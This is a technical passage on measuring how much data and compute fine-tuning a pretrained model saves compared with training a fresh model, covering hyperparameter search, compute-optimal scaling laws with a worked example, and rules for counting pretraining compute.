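Good settings don't transfer reliably between runs. When Kim and colleagues found the best weight decay for a 150-million-parameter model and used it for larger ones, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. Lovelace and colleagues found that a weight decay of 1.0 reduced the overfitting constant P by about 70% but raised the loss when the model saw its data only once. With 250 million unique tokens, their formula predicts that a weight decay of 1.0 gives a lower loss only above about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Using the same weight decay for every run would therefore distort some points on a savings curve.

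Kim and colleagues start from a best guess, then raise and lower each setting by one notch while holding the others fixed. If a change helps, they adopt it and repeat the process, stopping when no change helps. With three settings, that means checking six neighbours of the final choice. This procedure could miss a better combination further away, though they saw no sign of this in their early experiments.

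### Why tuning has to stop somewhere

As with architecture, someone may always find better settings for the fresh model. For example, Kim and colleagues' models saw their data in the same order on every pass. When Min tested that choice on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reshuffling the sequences lowered its loss from 3.011 to 2.977.

Training the fresh model fully can take too long to be practical. Min extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens, and estimated that getting close to the lowest possible loss would take about 214 passes over the data, or 22.6 years on 6,144 processors. Min calls these figures illustrative because they go far beyond the models in the experiments. But a tester would learn little about practical alternatives to fine-tuning from a baseline that takes decades to train.

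Tuning also uses up task data. Xu, Wu and colleagues set aside 10 million tokens for validation alongside 100 million for training, which adds only 10%. Suppose fine-tuning needs 1,000 examples, the fresh model needs 40,000, and both searches use the same 500 validation examples. Counting those examples lowers the savings ratio from 40 to 40,500 / 1,500 = 27. With so few validation examples, a long search may also pick settings that did well by luck, so the final scores should come from test examples that neither search used.

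Using the pretrained model's settings for the fresh model can exaggerate the gap between them, but tuning the fresh model separately doesn't always close it. A fresh detector that He and colleagues trained on 1,000 images scored 3.5 with settings chosen for the pretrained one. Searching for settings that suited the fresh detector raised its score to 5.4, which closed 30% of the gap to the pretrained detector's 9.9.

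In a test of latent capability, treating the fresh and fine-tuned models equally matters more than finding the best possible fresh model, and a modest search for both is enough. A tester has reason to search longer if the goal is to learn how hard the task is. In either case, the tester should fix the number of runs in advance and report the ratio after half the runs and after all of them. If the ratio is still falling between those points, the final value is only an upper limit.

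## What do compute-optimal scaling results imply for the fresh model?

A larger fresh model learns more from each token but uses more compute on it, so a tester who can choose the model's size has to balance the two. Researchers have estimated the best balance by training hundreds of models and fitting scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data. These estimates can replace part of the search for a good fresh model, but most of them come from general text, so they are only a starting point for a narrow task.

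### The formula and the best split

The usual formula for a language model that sees each token once is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the test loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the irreducible loss, which even an infinitely large network with unlimited data would have. The second term is the extra loss from a finite network, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers fit the constants E, A, B, α and β to their training runs.

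Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger network has to train on fewer tokens if the compute budget C is fixed. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, derive the split with the lowest loss. Written out in full, the steps are:

1. Replace D with C / 6N: L = E + A · N^(−α) + B · (6N / C)^β
2. Set the derivative with respect to N to zero: −αA · N^(−α−1) + βB · (6 / C)^β · N^(β−1) = 0
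3. Multiply by N and put D back in: αA / N^α = βB / D^β
4. Solve for N: N* = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C / 6)^(β/(α+β))
5. Divide C / 6 by N*: D* = (βB / αA)^(1/(α+β)) · (C / 6)^(α/(α+β))

At the best split, making the network 1% larger lowers the loss by as much as adding 1% more data (step 3). If α and β are equal, the best size and the best amount of data both grow as the square root of compute. If α is larger than β, the size term shrinks quickly as the network grows, so more of any extra compute should go to data than to size.

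In a savings comparison, the tester instead fixes the loss and looks for the least compute that reaches it. The condition in step 3 still holds, so the size term makes up a share β/(α+β) of the excess loss, L − E, and the data term makes up the rest. The tester can then work out N from the size term and D from the data term.

### How the recommended size changed

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made the first influential estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, which leaves C^0.27 for data. With 100 times the compute, the model should be about 29 times as large but train on only 3.5 times as many tokens.

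Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded, contrary to the 2020 estimate, that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so 100 times the compute calls for about 10 times as much of each. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion but trained on four times as much data, and it did better on a wide range of tasks. A tester who followed the 2020 estimate at a large budget would therefore make the fresh model too large and exaggerate the compute that fine-tuning saves.

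Pearce and Song attribute much of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the embedding parameters, which encode the vocabulary and word positions, and the compute those parameters use. Embeddings are a negligible part of a large model but about half of one with 20 million parameters, and many of the models in the 2020 study were small. When Pearce and Song used the formula above to simulate training runs over the same range of sizes and left out the embeddings, the best size appeared to grow as C^0.74 or C^0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted the embeddings and 0.74 when they didn't.

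*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) found other causes. It reproduced the 2020 setup on two collections of web text and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs in total.

| Setup (each row keeps the corrections above it, except as noted) | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
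| As in 2020 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the fall in the learning rate to each budget | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the batch size and optimizer settings for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The starting values are above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured an exponent of 0.88, then adjusted it to 0.73 to account for their large batches. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, but the exponent is near 0.5 even without learning-rate decay, though decay does lower the loss.

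Two of these corrections matter for small fresh models. One is counting the compute used by the output layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest, so a tiny fresh network could appear to need a tenth of the compute it actually needs. The other is shortening the warm-up. The 2020 warm-up was as long as the one in Hernandez and colleagues' Python experiments, and longer than some of the small models should have trained in total. At small compute budgets, shortening the warm-up and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5.

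The constants in the formula also needed correcting. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best split in three ways, only the third of which involved fitting the formula. At Chinchilla's scale, the third method gave about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the other two gave about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then refitted the formula to 240 runs.

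Besiroglu and colleagues' constants again give about 20 tokens per parameter. They traced the earlier mismatch to published constants that were rounded too much and a fitting program that stopped before it found the best values. The early stop also explains why the original margin of error was so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that the original advice on size and data held up under various changes.

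### A worked example

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and it reaches a loss of 2.5 after 100 million tokens. A loss of 2.5, in natural-log units, means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 8%. Fine-tuning takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. The scenario is hypothetical, but the constants for the fresh models are those of Besiroglu and colleagues:

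L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

The excess loss at the target is 2.5 − 1.8172 = 0.6828. For a fresh copy with 7 billion parameters, the size term is 0.1815, which leaves 0.5013 for the data term:

D = (2085.43 / 0.5013)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.8 billion tokens

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (7.8 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations

For the compute-optimal fresh model, the size term's share of the excess loss is 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658) = 51.3%, or 0.3500, and the data term is 0.3328:

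N = (482.01 / 0.3500)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 1.06 billion parameters

D = (2085.43 / 0.3328)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 24 billion tokens

C ≈ 6 × (1.06 × 10⁹) × (24 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations

The table adds a smaller and a larger fresh model that reach the same loss.

| Fresh model's parameters | Tokens needed | Compute | Savings in data | Savings in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 million | 256 billion | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 2,560 | 110 |
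| 1.06 billion (compute-optimal) | 24 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 36 |
| 7 billion (same network) | 7.8 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁰ | 78 | 78 |
| 70 billion | 4.8 billion | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 48 | 476 |

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter copy with the compute-optimal model raises the data saving from 78 to 240 and lowers the compute saving from 78 to 36. The compute-optimal model is smaller, so its size term is larger, and it needs a smaller data term to reach the same loss. That takes 3.1 times as many tokens. But the model has 6.6 times fewer parameters, so each token takes 6.6 times less compute, and total compute falls by a factor of about 2.2.

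Below the compute-optimal size, shrinking the network raises both savings. The 300-million-parameter model needs so many more tokens that its total compute rises, even though each token takes less compute. Under this formula, a network with fewer than about 155 million parameters could never reach a loss of 2.5, because its size term alone would be too large.

The best fresh model therefore depends on which resource the tester measures. The compute saving is smallest at 1.06 billion parameters. A fresh model twice that size needs only 15% more compute, and one half that size needs 26% more, so the compute saving stays between 36 and 46. Over the same range, the data saving falls from 604 to 138 as the model grows, and it keeps falling towards 34 at larger sizes. The formula leaves out overfitting, which would limit this fall in practice.

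A free-choice baseline for compute should therefore be the compute-optimal model, though its size only needs to be approximately right. A free-choice baseline for data should be a large network with strong regularisation. Using the compute-optimal model for both would greatly overstate the data saving.

How much the two baselines differ depends on the target loss. By the same formula, 7 billion parameters is the compute-optimal size for a target loss of about 2.17, which takes 144 billion tokens to reach. At that target, the fresh copy is the compute-optimal model. At any higher target loss, the copy is larger than the compute-optimal model.

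The constants matter too, though the correction by Besiroglu and colleagues makes little difference here.

| Constants | Both savings, same network | Data saving, compute-optimal | Compute saving, compute-optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 78 | 240 | 36 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, full precision | 80 | 269 | 36 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded as published | 114 | 391 | 51 |

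Rounding causes a larger error than the faulty fit because D depends on a power of about 1/β, so a small error in β produces a large error in the number of tokens. The original fit's error grows with scale, as its recommended number of tokens per parameter moves away from 20.

### From general text to a narrow task

The constants above describe models trained on each token once, using one collection of general text and one vocabulary. A loss of 2.5 would mean something different on Python or chemistry questions, and the formula for that data would have a different E.

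Scarce data is the most serious problem, since Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens and a fine-tuning dataset may have a million. With D at 1 million, the data term is 13.3, so the formula predicts a loss above 15 for a network of any size. Assigning equal probability to each of Chinchilla's 32,000 possible tokens would give a loss of only 10.4. The formula therefore can't predict how well a fresh model would do on a small dataset, or what size would suit it. Repeating the data extends the formula's range somewhat, but the formula must then be adjusted to count repeated tokens for less than new ones.

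Even within general text, the formula predicts less accurately beyond the sizes used to fit it. For models of a single language, *ATLAS* reports that the formula had an R² of 0.94 overall but only 0.68 on the largest models (1 would be a perfect prediction). A version that accounts for repeated data reached 0.88 on those models. In *Skaling* (2026), an alternative law had about a third of the standard formula's error on networks larger than those in the fit. But when both were fitted to a full grid of training runs, they did almost equally badly on the most distant predictions.

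Scaling laws also predict loss, while a capability test usually targets a task score. Porian and colleagues call this a general limitation of compute-optimal scaling, and add that most abilities elicited by prompting don't appear at the model sizes they trained. If a model's score depends only on its loss on the task, the compute-optimal size stays the same and the tester only has to convert the target score into a loss. The conversion has to use task loss because two models with the same loss on general text may score differently on a narrow task.

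Measuring the best size on the task itself is safer. For each of several compute budgets, the tester trains networks of different sizes and finds the size with the lowest loss. Porian and colleagues did this with seven sizes per budget, chosen so that the number of tokens per parameter ran from 1 to 100. The experiment took 3.0 × 10²⁰ operations. With a constant learning rate, they could use one run per size for every budget, which reduced the total to 1.5 × 10²⁰, about as much as training the compute-optimal model in the worked example. Tuning the settings took another 2.0 × 10²⁰, but they estimate that a search on smaller models would have found similar settings with a fourteenth of that.

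### When the model sees the data many times

Li and colleagues adapted the derivation for their electrocardiogram models, which trained on the same recordings many times. They let D be the number of different recordings, without counting repeats. In their experiments, networks of different sizes stopped improving after roughly the same number of passes, so compute is a constant times N × D, as with a single pass, and the derivation still holds. More passes change the network size a given budget can support, but not the exponents.

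If the number of passes does vary, as N^g · D^h, the best size becomes

N* ∝ C^(β / ((1+g)β + (1+h)α))

Min's experiments with repeated text suggest that g can be far from zero. With the best recipe, the smaller network needed 240 passes and one about ten times as large needed 32, which makes g about −0.88. With that g, the best size would grow as C^0.89 instead of C^0.5 if α and β were equal and the amount of data didn't affect the number of passes. Two sizes are too few to establish such a trend, but they show that a tester can't assume a constant number of passes.

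Li and colleagues also found that the best use of extra compute depends heavily on how the network learns. They pretrained each network on one collection of recordings, then trained a simple classifier on its outputs to recognise heart rhythms in a second collection.

| Network and training method | Exponent on best size | Growth in best size with 10 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer, labelled diagnoses | 0.10 | 1.3 times |
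| Convolutional network, labelled diagnoses | 0.21 | 1.6 times |
| Transformer, filling in hidden heartbeats | 0.73 | 5.4 times |

The two transformers use the same architecture and recordings, so the difference comes from the training method. For some other tasks, such as predicting a patient's sex or risk of death, the best size for the transformer trained on labels was below 100,000 parameters. A baseline that learns from labels alone may therefore need a much smaller network than one that is self-pretrained first. A tester who adds self-pretraining to the baseline needs to choose the network's size again.

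A large exponent β means that the data term shrinks quickly, which leaves model size as the bottleneck. In the main text, Li and colleagues correctly conclude that most of the extra compute for the transformer that fills in heartbeats should go into size. In their appendix, however, they misread the large β behind that result as a sign that this model benefits from more data rather than more parameters.

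Their comparison of published models also suggests that small fresh networks suit these tasks. The best model trained from scratch was a convolutional network with 513,000 parameters and an average AUROC of 0.812. The largest model trained from scratch had 61.9 million parameters and averaged 0.739. The best pretrained model had 90.9 million parameters and averaged 0.882. These networks differ in design as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

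### Pretraining changes the best size

A scaling law for fresh models may not apply to pretrained ones. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues, 2026) compared fresh and pretrained models on jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The models sorted simulated jets into ten classes by the kind of particle that produced them.

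The researchers built transformers of 12 sizes, from about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters. They trained some from random weights and pretrained the others on about 25.6 million jets from a related dataset. Pretraining varied only in the mixture of jets. Each model then trained on the ten-class task for up to 600,000 steps without seeing any jet twice. They repeated every run five times, found the best model size for each compute budget, and fitted a power law to the results.

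| Pretraining data | Exponent on best size | Exponent on best amount of task data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (fresh model) | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| Jets from light quarks and gluons | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| The same, plus jets from hypothetical particles that decay into two | 0.265 | 0.735 |
| The same, plus jets from hypothetical particles that decay into three or four | 0.283 | 0.717 |
| All of these | 0.224 | 0.776 |

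When compute for the task grows 100-fold, the best network size grows about 11-fold for a fresh network but only 2.8-fold for one with the full pretraining. Uslu and colleagues suggest that what a network learned in pretraining can replace some of its parameters. Pretraining on light quarks and gluons alone lowered the loss but hardly changed the exponent, so the effect depends on what the pretraining data contains. The mixtures that changed the exponent were both more varied and closer to the task, so the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and closeness.

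Hernandez and colleagues held the amount of task data fixed in their Python experiments, whereas here a smaller network can use its compute to train on more data. This difference may explain the apparent conflict with their finding that pretraining made larger networks more useful. Uslu and colleagues also found that pretraining helped the larger networks more.

The exact exponents are uncertain. Their stated margins of error, at most 0.005, come only from resampling the test jets. The study used one learning rate for every model size, although Porian and colleagues had shown that tuning can change the exponent. A second estimation method also showed the shift, but its formula fitted the data poorly. An earlier study of the same ten-class task, with a different kind of transformer, found α = 0.44 and β = 0.22, which imply an exponent of 0.33 for fresh models instead of 0.517.

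If the two exponents do differ, the best sizes for fresh and pretrained networks can match at only one compute budget. Using the same network for both will then nearly always mean that at least one model is not the best size for its compute. To find which route takes less compute, the tester should choose the size separately for each, if pretrained models of several sizes are available.

### Counting the compute used to answer

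A model also uses compute to produce each answer, at about 2N operations per token. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) includes this compute when choosing model size. It considers models that try each question k times and succeed if any attempt is right. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a fixed amount of compute for answering, a smaller model can make more attempts.

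They fitted two different scaling laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, and both favoured much smaller models trained on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They then tested real models, with equal budgets for training and answering, on predicting the last word of a passage. A 37-million-parameter model was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the best model trained at the usual ratio, which had 455 million parameters.

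By C ≈ 6ND, the smaller model trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and the larger one on about 9 billion. The answering budget allowed the smaller model 27 attempts per question and the larger one about 2. The advantage remained after fine-tuning. On science questions, a 149-million-parameter model scored 56.1%, while the best conventional one, with 901 million parameters, scored 29.0%. Fine-tuning did, however, move the best split partway back towards larger models.

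If the target level is a success rate over many attempts, the compute-optimal fresh model may be smaller, and need more training data, than a scaling law based on loss suggests. Fine-tuning would then save more data, but the compute it saves would depend on whether the tester counts the compute used for the attempts.

Counting the compute used to answer queries can also reverse the result of the worked example. Fine-tuning saves about 1.48 × 10²⁰ training operations compared with the 1.06-billion-parameter fresh model. But the fine-tuned model has 5.94 billion more parameters, so it uses about 1.19 × 10¹⁰ more operations for every token it processes in use. After about 12.5 billion tokens, the fresh model has used less compute in total. An engineer choosing a model for heavy use would have reason to count this, but it is irrelevant to whether the pretrained weights already held the capability.

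## Should the compute spent on pretraining be counted?

The worked example counted only the fine-tuning compute for the fine-tuned model, which gave a compute saving of 36 over the compute-optimal fresh model. This left out the compute used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) gives a figure of 2 trillion pretraining tokens for Llama 2, a family of open models whose smallest member is the same size. If the model in the example was pretrained on that many tokens, its pretraining took 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations, or 20,000 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

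### Three accounting rules

Let P be the compute spent on pretraining, F the compute spent on fine-tuning, and S the compute a fresh model needs to reach the same target level. A tester can charge for pretraining in three ways:

- treat it as already spent: savings ratio = S / F
- charge it in full: savings ratio = S / (P + F)
- share it equally among the n tasks the model serves: savings ratio = S / (P/n + F)

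With one task, sharing is the same as charging in full. As the number of tasks grows, the ratio approaches S / F. The two routes cost the same when S = P/n + F, so the break-even number of tasks is

n* = P / (S − F)

If fine-tuning takes as much compute as training from scratch, no number of tasks will repay the pretraining.

| Accounting rule | Compute charged to the fine-tuned model | Savings, compute-optimal fresh model | Savings, fresh copy of the network |
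| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already spent | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36 | 78 |
| Shared among 20,000 tasks | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 18 | 39 |
| Shared among 1,000 tasks | 8.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Charged in full | 8.4 × 10²² | 1/550 | 1/260 |

Under full charging, the fine-tuned route costs about 550 times as much as the compute-optimal fresh model. The break-even number is

n* = 8.4 × 10²² / (1.525 × 10²⁰ − 0.042 × 10²⁰) ≈ 566

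so about 570 equally costly tasks would have to share the bill. Against a fresh copy of the same network, 260 would be enough. If the tasks differ in cost, the condition is that their individual savings, S − F, add up to P.

It follows from the same number that fine-tuning still saves compute if the tester counts less than 1/566 of the pretraining toward this task, or about 3.5 billion of the 2 trillion tokens. Counting only a share would be sensible if anyone could tell which tokens the model learned the skill from.

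### The case for leaving it out

A test of latent capability measures what pretraining has already put into the weights. Hernandez and colleagues write that ignoring pretraining compute "makes sense" for someone using an existing model such as BERT or GPT-3, and they leave it out of their own compute comparison. Even when it is left out, fine-tuning doesn't always do better than training from scratch. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuned models did better than models trained from scratch with the same compute. With 10 billion characters, the best results at each compute budget were similar, and in *ATLAS* the models trained from scratch eventually overtook the fine-tuned ones.

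Ebbinghaus's savings score, which compares the original learning time L with the relearning time Lₜ, shows what goes wrong when a tester adds the original learning to the bill. If he had counted L as part of the relearning, the score would have been

Q = (L − (L + Lₜ)) / L = −Lₜ / L

which is never above zero, even for a list he remembered perfectly.

Counting all pretraining compute would make almost every general model fail the test for a latent capability, even a model that needed only a handful of examples. S / (P + F) can exceed 1 only if pretraining took less compute than learning this one task from scratch. Pretraining on trillions of tokens covers a huge range of subjects, so P is larger than S for almost any single task.

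The ratio would also depend on facts unrelated to the weights. If two models had identical weights but one took twice as much compute to train because its developer used inefficient methods, counting all the pretraining compute would give that model about half the savings ratio of the other. Dividing the pretraining compute among a model's uses has a similar flaw, because the ratio would rise whenever someone found a new use for the model.

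Filtered-pretraining baselines need different treatment because both models have been pretrained. It is better to give both the same amount of pretraining, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and leave it out of the ratio. Adding their 550 billion tokens of pretraining to both sides would turn a savings ratio of 10 into 1.0005.

### The case for counting it

The opposing argument is that a saving of 36 partly reflects earlier work, and that a fresh model trained with the same total compute might do as well. With unlimited task data, it would do better. By the scaling law from the worked example, 8.4 × 10²² operations would train a compute-optimal model with 27 billion parameters on 520 billion tokens to a loss of 2.04, well below the target of 2.5.

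Some experiments suggest that more training of any kind can make a network look better prepared. Lee and colleagues needed a second experiment with equal pretraining to rule this out. In He and colleagues' experiments, the detector trained from scratch caught up with the pretrained one when both had trained on about the same total number of pixels. A tester should therefore report the pretraining compute, P, or match it between models where possible, even if the savings ratio excludes it.

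But a comparison at equal total compute assumes that the fresh model has enough data to train on. The 520 billion tokens in the example are 5,200 times the size of the fine-tuning dataset. If the fresh model had only the same 100 million tokens, then under the formula for repeated data, training on them any number of times would be worth at most 1.6 billion new tokens. Its loss could not fall below about 2.7, so it would never reach the target, even with more compute. If it used the rest of its compute to train on general text, it would become another pretrained model.

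Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, met the same accounting problem in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate the predictions of a teacher model. Using the usual approximation for compute, their cost formula is

C ≈ 6N_S·D_S + a · 2N_T·D_S + b · 6N_T·D_T

The student has N_S parameters and trains on D_S tokens, and the teacher has N_T parameters and trained on D_T tokens. The factors a and b, each between 0 and 1, are the fractions of the compute for running and training the teacher, respectively, that are counted. Setting b to 1/n divides the teacher's training compute equally among n students.

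When the teacher's training compute was not counted, distillation beat ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grew with the size of the student. Ordinary training always gave the better student once the teacher's training was counted in full. Busbridge and colleagues say this is to be expected, because otherwise an indirect method would beat training the student directly with the same total compute. So if data is plentiful, counting the teacher's training in full largely decides the result before anyone runs the experiment.

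### Who pays for the pretraining?

Whether to count pretraining compute depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester wants to know what the weights contribute, pretraining compute should count as already spent. If the tester wants to know how hard the task is to learn, the answer is S, and P matters only if the fresh model can't learn the task without general data.

An engineer who wants the route that takes less compute should count only the compute still to be spent. For someone who downloads open weights, including someone who wants to misuse them, that excludes pretraining. A company that pretrains a model for a single product should count all of the pretraining compute, while a company with many uses for the model can divide it among them.

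Buss, Day-Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training*, worked out the break-even point for a real project. They train networks to imitate a slow simulation of particle showers in calorimeters, the detectors that measure particles' energy. Each new detector design needs its own network. They pretrained one network on 4 million showers from 10,000 simple simulated detectors, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 showers from a new detector. The fine-tuned network matched one trained from scratch on 100,000 showers.

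The saving in data was therefore 100, but the saving in compute was only 2.4, because fine-tuning took 125 GPU-hours and training from scratch took 304. Pretraining took 852 GPU-hours, so

n* = 852 / (304 − 125) ≈ 4.8

and the pretrained network would pay for itself after about five detectors. For the processor time needed to simulate the training showers, the break-even point was 11 detectors.

These figures assume that every detector needs as much compute as the one tested. Buss and colleagues say that a detector close to the pretraining data may need almost no fine-tuning, and that the savings would then offset the pretraining immediately. By their formula, breaking even would still take 852 / 304 ≈ 2.8 such detectors. They also tried a much smaller pretraining run of 45 GPU-hours, which would break even with the first detector. But with 1,000 showers, the resulting network was less accurate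 than the one with full pretraining, so the two break-even points are for networks of different accuracy.

Pretraining doesn't always use most of the compute. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) reports on networks that solve visual puzzles and are trained again on each puzzle. Pretraining took 1,181 GPU-hours across all the networks, while the experiments with puzzle-by-puzzle training took about 3,720, or 76% of the total.

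The engineer's answer can change again once the model is in use. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) argues that a smaller model can match a fine-tuned large one on a specialist subject if the specialist data goes into its pretraining. The smaller model uses less compute per answer, and these savings eventually offset the compute spent on pretraining it, so fine-tuning the large model can end up using more compute overall.

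### When reuse pays even at full price

Counting earlier training doesn't always reverse the result. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *μpscaling Small Models*, calculated savings both with and without it. Their method, upscaling, turns a trained network into a wider one:

1. Copy each unit several times and rescale the weights, so that the wider network gives the same outputs as the original.
2. Add a little random noise to the weights, so that the copies can learn different things.
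3. Train the wider network.

They compared this with training the wide network from random weights, and measured the compute the upscaled network needed to match the lowest loss of the randomly initialized one. The table gives compute in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. SGD and AdamW are two methods of adjusting the weights.

| Network and data | Training the base model | Training after upscaling | Wide network from scratch | Savings without the base model | Savings with it |
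| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four-layer network, forest data, SGD | 740 | 598 | 11,326 | 18.9 | 8.5 |
| Four-layer network, forest data, AdamW | 740 | 3,031 | 11,326 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| ResNet, photographs | 66,547 | 132,985 | 265,970 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-2, web text | 10,615,488 | 6,539,099 | 37,929,809 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

For the ResNet, the total including the base model is 199,532 TFLOPs, still less than the 265,970 TFLOPs for training from scratch. All four cases still show a saving when the base model is counted, because the base models were small and had already learned the same task from the same data. Training each base model took between 7% and 28% of the compute needed to train the wide network from scratch. In the 7-billion-parameter example, by contrast, pretraining takes 550 times as much compute as training the fresh model.

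Ma and colleagues consider it pessimistic to count all the pretraining compute, since this is fair only if someone trains the base model solely for upscaling and uses it once. They also consider the compute used to choose the noise level and learning rate. For GPT-2 this was 19,679,775 TFLOPs, more than training the base model and the upscaled one together. Adding it to the upscaled training alone lowers the saving from a factor of 5.8 to 1.4. Adding both the tuning and the base model, which the paper doesn't do, brings the total to 36,834,362 TFLOPs and lowers the saving to 1.03. The researchers expect tuning to matter less for larger models, because they can do it on small ones.

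The ResNet's target was its loss on the training images, but the network trained from scratch did better on new images. Upscaling might have saved nothing if the target had been based on validation data. The wide GPT-2 model was also a weak baseline. It trained on 5 billion tokens, no more than about four per parameter, so a smaller model trained from scratch would probably have reached the same loss with less compute.

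That may explain why Liew and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about a related method. They found that if no pretrained model exists, training a compute-optimal model from scratch beats training a small one and then enlarging it. Their from-scratch model could be any size, whereas the one in the upscaling experiments had to match the enlarged network.

### Sparse upcycling and the sunk cost

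*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) proposed a related method for reusing "sunk" training costs. It turns an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain several parallel sub-networks (the experts) and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Every expert starts as a copy of the trained layer it replaces, and the router starts from random weights.

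On language tasks, a mixture of experts trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after using about 120% of the compute used to train the original network. If the original network's compute is treated as already spent, upcycling is a good choice for anyone with a smaller compute budget than that. If it is counted in full, it makes up 100% of the 120%, so upcycling saves compute only if the further training takes less than about 20% of the original compute.

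In later experiments, the catch-up point was much lower. *OLMoE* (2024) upcycled a 1-billion-parameter model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the network trained from scratch caught up after using 25% of the original model's compute. If the original pretraining is counted in full, upcycling used at least four times as much compute as starting from scratch. *OLMoE* suggests that the original weights were already so well suited to an ordinary network that they left little room to explore. The percentages are also hard to compare across experiments, because any later budget looks small next to a very long pretraining run.

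*Skywork-MoE* (2024) also bases its rule of thumb on the compute used to train the original model. It recommends upcycling when the new training budget is far below that amount, and training from scratch when the budget is at least twice that amount.

The formula fitted by Liew and colleagues suggests that a pretrained model can need more further training than a fresh one needs in total to reach the same result. For a mixture of eight experts built from a 1-billion-parameter model, they estimate a threshold of about 4 billion tokens. If the original and the upcycled network each train on that many, a fresh network also needs only 4 billion to match the result, so pretraining saves nothing even if its compute isn't counted. With larger amounts in both stages, the fresh network needs fewer tokens than the upcycled one. Liew and Kato later found a similar pattern when they doubled a model from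 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters by stacking copies of its layers. The enlarged model led at first, but the fresh one overtook it with enough training. So even when P is left out of the total, it can still affect how much compute the next stage needs.

### When the pretraining figure is missing

Calculating the savings ratio S / F doesn't require knowing P, which helps when the developer publishes neither the model's size nor the amount of training data. If a tester can fine-tune a closed model only through the developer's service, even F may be unknown, because it depends on the number of parameters. The tester can still measure the savings in data by counting task examples.

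Compute figures can be missing for published research models too. *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers* (2025) covers models that find relationships between people, places and other things in text. It found only 11 model papers that clearly reported their compute use. Its estimates for pretraining one of these models, CorefBERT, range from 288 to 2,112 GPU-hours, and some other entries are blank.

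*Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (Peña and Herbold, 2026) compared further pretraining of existing models with training from scratch on bug reports, developer discussions and similar text. Reusing a model nearly always gave better results, whether the two routes were matched in tokens or in compute. Neither comparison counted the original pretraining. The compute budget was 6.01 × 10¹⁸ operations, the paper's estimate of what it took to pretrain the larger version of BERT. Counting the original pretraining in full would therefore double the compute for reusing that model, although published estimates can differ greatly even for a well-known model.

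But Komatsuzaki and colleagues estimate 5 × 10²⁰ operations for the same model, 83 times as much. The lower figure is based on 3.3 billion tokens, about the size of BERT's training set, so it appears to leave out repeated passes over the data. If the higher figure is right and all of the pretraining is counted, reuse would take 84 times as much compute as the new training alone.

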